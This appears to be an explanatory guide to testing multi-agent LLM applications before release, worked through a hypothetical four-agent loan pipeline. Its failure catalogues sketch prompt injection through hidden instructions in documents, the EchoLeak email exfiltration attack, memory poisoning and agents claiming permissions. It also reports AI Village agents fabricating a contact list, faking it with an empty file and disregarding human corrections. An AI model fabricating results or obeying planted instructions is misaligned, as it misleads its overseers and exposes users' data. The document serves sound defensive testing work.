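# Testing multi-agent LLM applications for robustness, safety and bias before release

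## What a multi-agent LLM application is and why it needs its own tests

A multi-agent LLM application is software in which several AI agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), split a task and pass work to one another. Companies build them to answer customers' questions, write and check code, or turn submitted documents into organized records. Developers often start from a framework, which is reusable software for creating and connecting agents. Microsoft's AutoGen is one of the best known.

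Framework makers leave much of the testing to the people who use their frameworks. In the responsible-AI FAQ for *AutoGen*, its developers describe the library as meant for research and tell readers not to use it in downstream applications (products built on it) without further detailed evaluation of robustness, safety, harm and bias. AutoGen now receives only bug fixes, security patches and stability updates, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. In the documentation for its successor, Agent Framework, Microsoft also makes developers responsible for "carefully reviewing and testing applications" in the context of their own use cases.

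The AutoGen FAQ doesn't define its four terms, and their ordinary meanings overlap. Robustness means the application keeps giving correct results when conditions get worse, such as when a document arrives as a crooked scan, a database stops responding, or one agent makes a mistake. Safety means the application stays within what its developer allows, even when someone tries to push it further, so an application that follows an instruction hidden in an uploaded file is unsafe.

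Harm is damage to people, and the risk of it depends heavily on how the application is used. In its guidance on finding harms, Microsoft compares a system that summarises online articles with one that summarises doctors' notes. Both do the same task, but an inaccurate summary of doctors' notes carries a higher risk of harm. Bias is a systematic difference in how the application treats or portrays groups of people. It is hard to spot in individual cases because, according to Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, it may emerge only through patterns across users. For example, a single refusal letter can look reasonable even if sorting a thousand of them by sex or age would reveal bias.

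### Agents, hand-offs and topologies

A language model on its own can only generate text, as Microsoft explains on its Agent Framework blog. An agent is a model inside a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), breaks the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts, and observes the outcome, then starts again. The agent acts through tools, which are functions or services that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a database search or a program that sends email. An agent confirming an address might query a postal database, find nothing, and try a different spelling, whereas a fixed script would have stopped at the first failure.

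A hand-off occurs when one agent passes work or information to another. Its format can affect whether the receiving agent notices missing information. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate plain-text request that omits the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with a field for each item, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

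An application's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one produced, so a mistake passes to later agents. In an orchestrator topology, a manager agent coordinates specialists. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a manager that turns the task into a plan, assigns the parts, checks progress after each round and revises the plan when work stalls. The manager is the weak point because the specialists do not see the whole task and generally cannot tell if it has been divided badly. In a group discussion, the agents share one conversation and work towards a joint answer, but they may agree on a wrong one. Microsoft also offers patterns in which agents work in parallel or transfer control according to context, and real applications mix all of these.

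### Model, framework and application

A finished product has three layers, and it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of another. The model comes from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which tests its general behaviour. The framework connects the agents. The developer uses both to build the application, which has its own prompts, tools, data and rules and is the only layer customers use directly.

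Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency FAQs* describe Agent Framework as "a development framework rather than a deployed AI system". Microsoft checks that the framework's components function, that they work together in multi-agent scenarios, and that the versions for different programming languages behave alike. It leaves accuracy and safety tests to the developer because the results depend on the model and the particular application.

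The AutoGen team tried the framework on six sample applications, including mathematics problems and supply-chain optimisation, and measured mainly how often the system solved the task. It also used a hostile agent to try to talk the default assistant out of its safeguards, and 1 of 70 attempts produced text that a content filter would have flagged. That is a decent result for the default assistant, but very weak evidence of how a lender's application with access to bank statements would behave, because the prompts, tools and possible damage are different. The FAQ lists risks that several agents may add or amplify: private data moving through conversations, decisions that are hard to trace, people relying too much on the result, and unintended effects when agents act on outside systems.

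### A lender with four agents

A hypothetical lender receives 2,000 loan applications a month and handles them with a chain of four agents. An intake agent reads the applicant's documents and fills in a record. An assessor agent applies the lender's rules to that record and proposes a decision. A reviewer agent checks the proposal, and a letter agent sends the applicant the result. Staff see a case only if the reviewer agent flags it.

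Researchers already build systems much like this one. *MASCA* (2025) presents a multi-agent system for credit assessment, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a home-loan process in which separate agents handle credit history, income, property value and the final decision. The lender's design departs from AutoGen's advice that a human should always take part in decisions about how to use a model's output, because no human takes part in decisions on unflagged cases.

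A care worker who earns 1,600 after tax every two weeks applies for a loan that would bring their debt repayments to 1,040 a month. The lender refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of monthly income. Twenty-six paychecks a year average about 3,467 a month, so repayments would take 30% of the care worker's income, and the lender should approve the loan.

The intake agent finds the figure 1,600 on the payslip and enters it as monthly income. The assessor divides 1,040 by 1,600, gets 65%, and proposes a refusal, which is the right decision for the record it received. The reviewer has the record, the rule and the proposal, but not the payslip. The arithmetic is correct and the proposal follows the rule, so the reviewer flags nothing. The letter agent then writes a refusal on grounds of affordability. The applicant has lost a loan because the income was recorded wrongly, and no person at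 the lender has seen the case.

The error could have entered at another step. The intake agent might have recorded the pay period correctly in a free-text comment that the assessor then overlooked. The letter agent might have written an approval letter to someone the lender had refused, and no agent checks its work because it runs after the reviewer.

A simple error in reading a payslip can also lead to bias. If fortnightly pay is more common in jobs held mostly by women, most of the applicants wrongly refused will be women, even though no agent used the applicant's sex.

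*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a process in which each agent writes to its own database in its own format, with no link between the agents' entries. An investigator can see from the first agent's entry that it found a credit score of 738 and recommended moving on to the income check, but cannot tell from that entry whether the check took place. If the care worker complained, the lender's staff would have the same problem unless the developer had recorded the whole path of each application.

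### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Imagine that the lender's developer had tested every agent separately before release. The assessor received correct records and made correct decisions. The reviewer received proposals in which the developer had planted arithmetic slips and misapplied rules, and caught 90% of them. Write *e* for the share of applications in which the intake agent misreads the income, and *d* for the share of those misreadings that the reviewer catches. If every misreading that gets through changes the decision, the number of wrong letters a month is

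2,000 × *e* × (1 − *d*).

With *e* at 2% and *d* at 90%, the developer expects 4 wrong letters. But the 90% was measured on a different kind of mistake. The reviewer never receives the payslip, so its chance of catching a misread one is close to zero, and the actual number of wrong letters is about 40. The separate test results were all accurate, but they did not cover what happens when one agent's faulty output becomes the next agent's input. The developer would find that only by giving the application a payslip and reading the letter it produces.

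Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They explain that an agent typically accepts what it receives from another agent as a valid premise, whereas a human colleague might question an odd number. In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents then buy materials, book overtime and hire trucks for ten times the real demand.

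Adding a checker that runs on the same model helps less than it seems to, because it will probably miss the same errors. Even if the lender's reviewer sees the payslip, it may well misread 1,600 as monthly income too.

Something similar has happened in practice. In 2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person contact list. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Reid and colleagues report that the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents came from more than one company, so using a mix of models did not prevent the problem either.

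Agents can also fail together when none of them makes a mistake. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this formally with a deliberately small example. A forbidden outcome requires two capabilities, and one agent has only the first while another has only the second. Neither agent can cause the outcome alone, so each passes any test for it, but they can cause it once connected. At the lender, one agent might have access to applicants' bank statements and another might be able to send letters. Together, they could send one applicant's statement to another applicant.

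The proof depends on a step that needs both capabilities. If every step towards a forbidden outcome needed only one earlier capability, some single agent could reach that outcome by itself and would fail its own test. The proof does not show how often real applications contain such combinations, but it does show that testing each agent separately cannot guarantee that the whole application is safe.

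Some ordinary business software is simpler than this description may suggest. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their 2026 report, they found that few connect agents by design, and that tightly limited customer-facing systems often have only one agent active at a time. Those systems typically pass the original request along in full, which leaves little room for misunderstanding, so hand-offs are less of a risk than in a system where ten agents talk freely. But the lender's application is also a simple chain, and it went wrong because the first step did not pass on one document. Whether a chain has such a gap depends on how the whole system fits together, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together in a controlled environment, in the configuration that will go live.

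Methods for testing multi-agent applications are still new. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but lists practices for multi-agent systems as still under research.

### What tests of single agents and models contribute

The smaller tests are still useful. Many cascades begin with one agent's error, so an agent that makes fewer errors passes fewer on. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure. The lender's developer can run the intake agent alone on thousands of payslips in every format the lender is likely to meet, which takes far less computing than sending each one through four agents. These tests also help to find the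 cause when the whole application fails. If the assessor makes the right decision whenever it receives a correct record, the developer can look for the fault in an earlier agent.

Developers can test the bare model before choosing it to find tendencies the application would inherit, such as making up facts or repeating stereotypes from the training data. These tests cannot show what the model will do with the lender's prompts and tools.

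*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out measures for the whole system, for each agent and for coordination between agents. For the system, a developer records the share of tasks completed correctly, the time taken and the total cost. For each agent, the developer records its accuracy, how many of its messages were useful and how much it contributed to the result. For coordination, the developer checks whether the agents duplicated work or left gaps. In the lender's case, every agent could score well while the share of correct letters was low, which would suggest a problem in the hand-offs.

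A single-agent baseline, which gives the entire job to one agent and compares the results, is also worth running. *MASCA* includes such a comparison for credit assessment. If one agent handles the lender's applications as well as four, the extra hand-offs add risk without any benefit. Microsoft advises developers to write an ordinary function instead of using an agent wherever a function can do the task. Converting fortnightly pay to monthly income needs only a function, which a conventional software test can check. The intake agent would still have to read the pay period correctly from the payslip.

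## Choosing what to test and setting the pass marks

No developer can test everything that four connected agents might do, so the lender's developer has to choose what to test. This takes five steps, all completed before the first test: listing the parts of the system, establishing who controls the agents, listing what could go wrong, judging how much harm each failure would do, and writing down which result counts as a pass.

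### List the parts of the system

For every agent, the inventory lists the exact model version, the prompt, the tools and their permissions, any memory that lasts between runs, and the channels through which information arrives and leaves. It also records every point where a person must approve something. A shortened version for the lender looks like this:

| Agent | Reads | Can do | Passes work to |
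|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The applicant's uploaded documents | Create the applicant's record | Assessor |
| Assessor | The record and the lending rules | Propose a decision | Reviewer |
| Reviewer | The record, the rules and the proposal | Flag a case for staff | Letter agent, or staff |
| Letter | The decision, the record and the applicant's address | Send a letter or email | The applicant |

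Even the short version shows two gaps in the chain. No agent after intake sees the original documents, and nothing checks the letter agent, which is the only one that can send anything outside the company.

Prompts and tool descriptions belong in the inventory alongside the code. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) advises developers to fix the version of every outside tool and to treat its plain-language description as code. An agent reads that description to learn how to use the tool. If the supplier of an address-lookup tool added a line telling agents to include the applicant's full record in each query, the lender's agent might comply, even though no program had changed.

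Developers can easily miss channels between agents. Two agents that write to the same folder are connected even if they never exchange a message, which is how one empty file misled a whole group of agents in AI Village. Shared accounts also need care, because if several agents use one login, the developer cannot tell from the logs which of them acted. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues recommend giving each agent a unique identifier, so that the developer can set its permissions separately and trace its actions.

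For each approval point, the developer should write down what the person sees. Staff who open a flagged case at the lender might see the payslip, or only the assessor's summary of it. In a year of attacks on working systems, Microsoft's red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other kind of failure. Its methods included wearing people down with repeated requests and splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The team advises developers to build the approval screen from the tool calls, because an agent's description of what it is about to do may be misleading.

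### Establish who controls the agents

In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them, as with an internal help desk. A system stays in this tier even if the organisation buys the model from another company, because the buyer and the vendor then jointly run one agent.

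Under federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under agreed rules. For example, a purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent under a standing contract. Neither company can put the other's agent into its own test environment. They can test together, or each can build imitations of the other's agent, but the accuracy of an imitation depends on guesses about how the real agent behaves.

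Open environments have no shared rules. Reid and colleagues advise treating every outside agent in them as potentially hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

Reid and colleagues warn that developers may misclassify systems designed for human customers. If an applicant asks an AI browser or a personal agent to fill in the form and upload the documents, that agent becomes part of the lender's system and the lender can't control it, even though the system appears to have singular governance because the lender runs all four of its own agents. Governance is federated if the applicant has logged in and accepted terms of use, and can be relied on to follow them. Otherwise it is open. The report gives document processing as an example of an open system, since a customer's agent may have written the document.

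This changes what the lender has to test. An agent can submit the same application forty times with small variations to learn which version succeeds. It can also find a flaw in the lender's agent and exploit it without being told to by its owner. For example, a personal agent trying to get a loan might discover that the lender's intake agent treats any figure marked "net pay" as monthly income, and upload a payslip for a quarterly bonus.

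For open environments, Reid and colleagues describe one option, which is to give the agents narrow goals and few tools and then attack the system in two ways. In adversarial testing, the testers act as the outside party. In containment testing, they take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the agent's restrictions. At the lender, a tester could take over the letter agent's tools and try to email an applicant's record to an arbitrary address. If the email goes through, the application is relying on the model's good behaviour to keep records private.

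### List what could go wrong

Several organisations publish catalogues of failures in multi-agent systems. The catalogues overlap less than their titles suggest, mainly because some cover mostly mistakes and others mostly attacks.

The Gradient Institute's lists are mostly about mistakes. In 2025, Reid and colleagues named six failure modes for agents that one organisation controls:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's error spreads to others.
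- **Inter-agent communication failures:** information is lost or misread between agents, or a conversation goes round in circles.
- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce one another's errors when they should be checking them.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
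- **Mixed motive dynamics:** each agent pursues a sensible goal, and the combined result is poor.

That report focuses on unreliable models because they posed most of the risk to organisations at the time. It does not cover hostile agents.

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report adds tables of risk factors, which are conditions that make failure more likely. It lists ten for systems under singular governance, nine more for federated systems and six more for open ones. The tables include when each factor applies, so a developer can check them against the inventory. At least four of the first ten apply to the lender. Its agents can pass free-text comments to one another, and no agent compares the final letter with the applicant's documents. All four agents may run on the same model and share its weaknesses, and they decide more cases than the staff could read.

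Microsoft's taxonomy has the widest range. The first version, by Bryan and colleagues, appeared in April 2025 and lists 27 failures under the headings of security and safety. It covers attacks such as memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information for an agent to recall later, as well as bias amplification and "harms of allocation", where a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. Neither Gradient's lists nor OWASP's has an entry for unequal treatment of groups.

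The second version, from June 2026, adds seven categories, all concerning attacks. One is session context contamination, in which an attacker supplies information early in a long task to skew later steps. Another is inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have and a manager agent accepts the claim. The update alone gives developers a good list of attacks but nothing on bias.

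OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its free security guidance, published its current list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect six of the ten entries to named incidents. The entries are:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
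6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates goal hijack with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker hides instructions in an email. When the user asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. An applicant could hide instructions in a payslip the same way.

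The OWASP list covers attacks and also cascades that start with an honest error. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down healthy systems in response. But the list has no entry for two cooperating agents that misunderstand each other, which is one of the most common failures in Gradient's account. OWASP's companion guide, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, covers defences and assurance testing. MAST, a taxonomy built from records of failed multi-agent runs, is more useful for diagnosing the results of robustness tests.

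These catalogues probably underrepresent subtle failures. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases record harms only once they become public, and that companies rarely report the subtler failures they find internally. A catalogue that draws on known incidents will therefore lean towards dramatic ones, such as a deleted database. None of the catalogues includes misreading fortnightly pay as monthly pay, which the lender's developer is more likely to learn about from loan officers and the complaints file.

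Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each entry, the developer asks whether the failure could happen in this application, under what conditions, and whether any existing control would detect or prevent it. The developer can drop entries that don't apply, but should write down the reason and check it carefully. For example, Microsoft's category of visual attacks on computer-use agents is relevant to the lender even though none of its agents operates a screen. The category includes instructions hidden in images that an agent has to interpret, and the intake agent routinely reads scanned documents.

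### Judge how much harm each failure would do

The catalogues describe how systems fail but not how bad the results would be. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is the way something goes wrong, from a risk, which also includes its probability and the severity of its consequences. They left severity out of their 2025 report because it depends on the deployment, as when a wrong date matters far more in a court filing than in a newsletter.

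For each failure still on the list, the developer can ask who it affects, how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether the harm can be undone, and whether the person affected can find out about it and contest it.

At the error rate assumed earlier, the intake agent misreads the income of 40 applicants a month, and the lender wrongly refuses them. The harm to each is substantial, since someone who needs money may turn to a more expensive lender. The original lender can reverse the decision if it learns of the mistake quickly, but the only reason given in the letter is that the loan is unaffordable. The care worker doesn't know that the lender recorded an income of 1,600 a month, so has nothing specific to dispute. Printing the income figure in the letter would make the error much easier to contest.

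Now suppose that once a year the letter agent attaches one applicant's bank statement to another applicant's letter. This affects far fewer people, but the lender cannot undo the disclosure, and the applicant whose statement was sent may never find out.

Multiplying probability by severity is a common way to rank risks, and it is useful for a rough first ordering. It works badly here because the two harms have no common unit. Is one leaked bank statement worth ten wrong refusals, or a hundred? Any answer would be arbitrary, and it would settle the ranking. It is better to keep different kinds of harm apart:

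- **Lost opportunity:** an applicant who could repay a loan is refused one.
- **Financial loss:** an applicant gets a loan they can't repay, or the lender loses money to fraud.
- **Privacy loss:** someone sees information they had no right to see.
- **Degrading treatment:** a letter insults the applicant, or comments on gambling or medical bills that appear in their bank statement.
- **Harm to third parties:** the application exposes or misuses the details of someone who never applied, such as a former partner named on a joint account.

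Separating them also shows which failures will never produce a complaint. If the intake agent enters an applicant's quarterly bonus as monthly pay and the lender approves the loan as a result, the applicant will be pleased at least until repayments begin. A lender that judged harm only by complaints would learn of wrong refusals but miss wrong approvals like this one.

### Write the pass marks before seeing the results

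A pass mark is the worst result the developer will accept on a test. Someone should write it down, sign it and date it before anyone runs the test. A team that has worked for months and finds that 1.4% of refusals are wrong will be tempted to decide that 1.4% is acceptable. The team can still change a written mark, but the change will be visible and someone will have to sign it.

For harm that the lender can repair, the mark can come from a simple calculation. If *N* is the number of people exposed to a failure each month, and *H* is the largest number of resulting cases that the lender could reliably find and put right, the highest acceptable failure rate is

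*t* = *H* / *N*.

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 monthly applicants are paid fortnightly, and the lender could find and correct one wrong decision a month among them. The pass mark for that group is then a maximum error rate of 1/200, or 0.5%. The error rate of the lender's own staff gives another limit. If loan officers wrongly refuse 0.3% of these applicants today, a pass mark of 0.5% would be hard to defend.

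The pass mark has to apply to each group separately. Suppose an intake agent reads 2,000 payslips a month and gets 98% of them right. If all 40 errors are in the 200 payslips from applicants paid fortnightly, the agent misreads one in five of that group's payslips.

An overall average causes worse problems when it mixes failures of different severity. For example, the lender might test two versions of its application on 1,000 cases each. Version A writes 970 correct letters, and its 30 errors are all wrong decisions that the lender can reverse. Version B writes 985 correct letters, but two of its 15 errors involve sending out a stranger's bank statement. Version B still has the higher average score, 98.5% to 97%.

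Giving leaks more weight doesn't solve the problem. Write *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the failure rates on each hazard, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the weights. A weighted average passes the application whenever

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … ≤ *T*,

where *T* is a single overall limit. Because the terms add up, fewer wrong refusals can always pay for some number of leaks. A heavier weight raises the price of a leak, but the trade remains possible. Separate pass marks rule it out, because they require *r*₁ ≤ *t*₁, *r*₂ ≤ *t*₂ and so on for every hazard at once. Version B then fails on privacy, however good its decisions are.

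The lender's plan might contain the following eight hazards. The marks are invented for this example, and another lender could defend different ones.

| Hazard | Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intake agent misreads income, and the lender refuses a good applicant | Complete runs on payslips with a known correct income, for every pay period | Share of wrong refusals, separately for each pay period | At most 0.5% in each group |
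| The lender approves a loan the applicant can't afford | Complete runs on documents with bonuses, one-off payments and several existing debts | Share of cases approved that the rules would refuse | At most 0.5% |
| The letter contradicts the decision | Software compares each letter with the recorded decision | Number of mismatches | 0 |
| A letter exposes details of another applicant or a third party | Runs in which each person's documents contain a unique made-up phrase | Number of phrases that turn up in someone else's letter | 0 |
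| Hidden instructions in a document take effect | Uploads with planted instructions, including text in images that people can't see | Attack success rate | 0 changed decisions or unauthorised messages; at most 2% halted runs |
| The application treats applicants differently because of sex or age | Matched-pair tests | Share of pairs with different decisions | No higher than for the same application run twice unchanged |
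| A letter insults or shames the applicant | Runs on bank statements that show gambling, benefits or medical bills; people read the letters | Number of letters that insult the applicant or mention these details needlessly | 0 |
| Staff miss errors in flagged cases | Known errors placed among flagged cases on a normal working day | Share of errors that staff catch | At least 95% |

The pass mark is zero failures for harm that the lender can't undo and for errors that it could easily catch. For example, an ordinary program can compare a letter with the decision on file, so the lender could block every mismatch before posting. A test with zero failures doesn't prove that the system will never fail in use, but it is stronger evidence when it includes more runs.

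The pass mark for matched pairs allows for chance. The same agent can give different answers to identical inputs, so some pairs will differ even if sex and age have no influence. Running unchanged applications twice shows how much variation to expect. The matched-pair test would still miss the bias that enters through fortnightly pay, because both applications in a pair have the same payslip. The test in the first row detects this bias by measuring each pay period separately.

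The last row is based on Reid and colleagues, who recommend slipping known errors into the cases that people review and comparing the results with what reviewers catch when they have plenty of time. If the lender's staff find 99% of the errors on a quiet day and 70% on an ordinary one, the workload is a likely cause of the drop, and a better prompt won't fix it.

### Look for failures that are not on the list

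A list made in advance contains only what somebody thought of, which is a serious problem for multi-agent systems because their distinctive failures arise from interactions that nobody designed. Reid and colleagues describe how the people who approve new systems face the same difficulty. Conventional risk assessment expects a complete list of what a system will do, and no one can write that list for an agent with broad freedom to act. Many projects therefore never get beyond the experimental stage, because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise.

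Microsoft's experience supports the objection. Its 2025 taxonomy came from interviews, threat modelling and early testing, with contributions from across the company. A year of red teaming then confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and found failures Microsoft had not anticipated. The lender's developer will miss some failures too, since even a large company with its own red team did.

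One option is to limit the system so that testers can list what it might do. The lender's agents work in a fixed order with few tools, so a list would cover much more of their behaviour than it would for a general-purpose assistant. Reid and colleagues say this is the usual way to get a system approved, but that it confines agents to narrow, procedural tasks. They also suggest treating an agent more like an apprentice, whose record builds up over time, although an agent can't be held to account as an apprentice can.

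The other answer is exploratory testing, in which people run the application without a particular hazard in mind and look for anything strange. They might feed it contradictory documents, submit an application in two languages, or read a hundred transcripts in full. Reid and colleagues advise starting in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as trust in the controls grows. The runs need to be long enough to reveal failures that appear only after many exchanges.

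Exploration can't replace the list. Testers who follow their curiosity choose odd cases on purpose, so their results don't give a failure rate, and a week without failures may only mean that they looked in the wrong places. Their findings should go back into the plan. If a tester notices that the letter agent sometimes promises applicants a second review that the lender doesn't offer, the developer adds a row for false promises and sets its pass mark before measuring how often they occur.

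## Building the test environment, repeating runs and scoring them

The lender's plan lists eight hazards and a pass mark for each. To measure the hazards, the developer has to build a test environment where the whole application can run without writing to real applicants, then decide how many runs to make and how to score them.

### Keep the agents real and fake their surroundings

Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method of testing before deployment. An agent's behaviour depends on everything it has already read and done, and testers cannot explore all those histories by entering prompts one at a time. A simulation includes the agents, the environment they act on, the infrastructure that carries their messages and the controls that limit them.

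In the test environment, the lender's four agents keep the model versions, prompts, tools and permissions they will have at release. The hand-offs and any filters on outgoing letters also stay the same. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so tests run before such a change are weak evidence about how the agent behaves after it. The developer replaces the applicants, their documents, the databases that the agents query and the recipients of the letters.

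The fake tools have to allow the same mistakes as the real ones. The fake mail service should accept any address, return the usual confirmation and store the letter. If it accepted only the applicant's own address, it would never record a letter to a stranger, even if the letter agent tried to send one. The fake database needs other applicants, including some who share a name, so that it's possible for the agents to leak someone else's bank statement. Because the developer writes every payslip, they know the correct income and decision for each case.

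The simulation must also have its own passwords and no network route to live systems, in case an agent does something unexpected. AutoGen's *Responsible AI FAQs* recommend running agent-written code in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments. The lender's agents write no code, but the developer can still isolate the whole test application by running it in containers.

Between runs, the developer should usually wipe the agents' memory so that one applicant's case can't affect the next. But the live application will handle thousands of cases in a row, so some tests should run a few hundred in sequence without wiping the memory. Caching can also spoil a test. AutoGen describes it as on by default, to control cost and increase reliability. If a cache returns a stored answer whenever it receives the same request, the application will look perfectly consistent because ten runs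 of one case will all repeat the first result.

Every run should leave a full transcript. MASEval's *CAMEL-AI* documentation describes a test harness for applications built on CAMEL, another multi-agent framework. The harness stores each agent's messages, tool calls and settings, and it can use a language model to play the customer. Separate recorders capture what no single agent's log contains, such as how the system divided a task and which agent received each part. One recorder reads CAMEL internals that may change with an update, so developers should check after each update that the transcripts are still complete.

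### How a simple simulation misleads

Every simulation leaves something out, and the omissions tend to make the application look better than it is. If the developer produces all the test payslips from one neat template, the intake agent never has to read a photo of a creased one. If an agent has only one tool in the test, the developer can't see whether it would choose the wrong tool from several. A ten-minute test won't reveal a problem that appears only after the agents have exchanged hundreds of messages.

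Reid and colleagues note that adding detail to a simulation may make it resemble real systems in general but harder to match to a particular one. The lender could check the match by running the intake agent on old payslips whose correct income its staff have confirmed. If the agent misreads 0.2% of the invented payslips and 0.4% of the real ones, the invented ones are too easy.

For gaps between simulation and reality that the developer can't measure, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor that reflects how large the gap might be. With a factor of 3, a simulated rate of 0.2% becomes 0.6%, which fails the lender's 0.5% limit. The choice of factor is a judgement, although a small supervised pilot can check it later. If a failure never occurred in testing, the factor has no effect because the observed rate is zero. In that case the developer should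 multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the clean result, which is often much larger than people expect.

### Run a single agent on the same cases

Each result from the four agents should be compared with a single-agent baseline. The single agent gets the same model, documents, lending rules and test cases, and runs the same number of times. It should also be allowed as much computing as the four agents use together, perhaps to check its own work. Otherwise the comparison may only show that more computing gives better answers.

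Suppose the developer runs both versions on 300 cases. The four agents get 288 right and the single agent gets 285. Both are right on 279 cases and both are wrong on 6, so the comparison depends on the other 15. The four agents are right on 9 of those and the single agent on 6. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 60% of the time, so the lender has no good evidence that dividing the work improved its decisions.

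The lender might still have a reason to keep four agents. A single agent that reads applicants' documents and can also send letters could obey a malicious instruction hidden in a payslip by sending a letter. In the lender's design, the intake agent reads the documents but can't send anything. The developer should therefore compare the single-agent and four-agent versions on every hazard in the plan.

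Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the application with human teams and with its own earlier performance. The lender already has a human baseline in the error rate of its loan officers.

### Why one run per case is not enough

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same application can make the right decision in one run and the wrong one in the next. A setting called temperature controls much of this randomness, but lowering it to zero doesn't remove all of it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) sent identical requests to four models at temperature zero and compared the answers in pairs. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs disagreed, depending on the model.

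Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much testers can miss by trying each question only once. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries.

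Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a family four times. For the same five models, the average fell to 86%. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the set includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The models also worked alone and without tools. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. These findings are still directly relevant to the lender, whose intake agent mainly reads images of documents.

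Developers can calculate the same kind of consistency score for their own applications. If a case is run *n* times and *c* of the runs are correct, the estimated chance that *k* runs would all be correct is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose the lender's application gets a case right in 7 of 8 runs. Its score for a single run is 87.5%. Its score for four correct runs is 35/70, or only 50%.

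A system with high average accuracy can still be inconsistent across repeated runs. If it is right 90% of the time on every case and its runs are independent, its chance of getting a case right eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it instead always succeeds on 90% of cases and always fails on the rest, its average accuracy is the same, but it gets 90% of cases right eight times in a row. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

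The two patterns produce the same number of wrong letters but need different repairs. If the application gets the care worker's case wrong in all eight runs, it probably lacks some information or misunderstands a rule, and running it again won't help. If it gets the case wrong in two of the eight, the developer could have it read the payslip several times and send the case to staff if the readings differ. Inconsistency is also unfair in itself, since two applicants with identical finances could get different decisions. It also helps attackers, who can keep trying until one attempt works, and the safety tests must take this into account.

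### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose the developer runs 300 different applications and finds no leaked details. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of getting 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is just under 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, or about 20 of the lender's 2,000 cases a month. For *n* clean runs, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/*n*.

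By the same arithmetic, the developer needs about 600 cases per pay period, with no failures, to support the lender's 0.5% limit on wrong refusals. With one failure, the requirement rises to about 950 cases, and with two, to about 1,260. The plan should state the number of cases and the permitted number of failures in advance. A rule that allows no failures can reject an application that meets the limit. If the true rate of wrong refusals is 0.3%, the chance of at least one failure in 600 cases is more than 80%.

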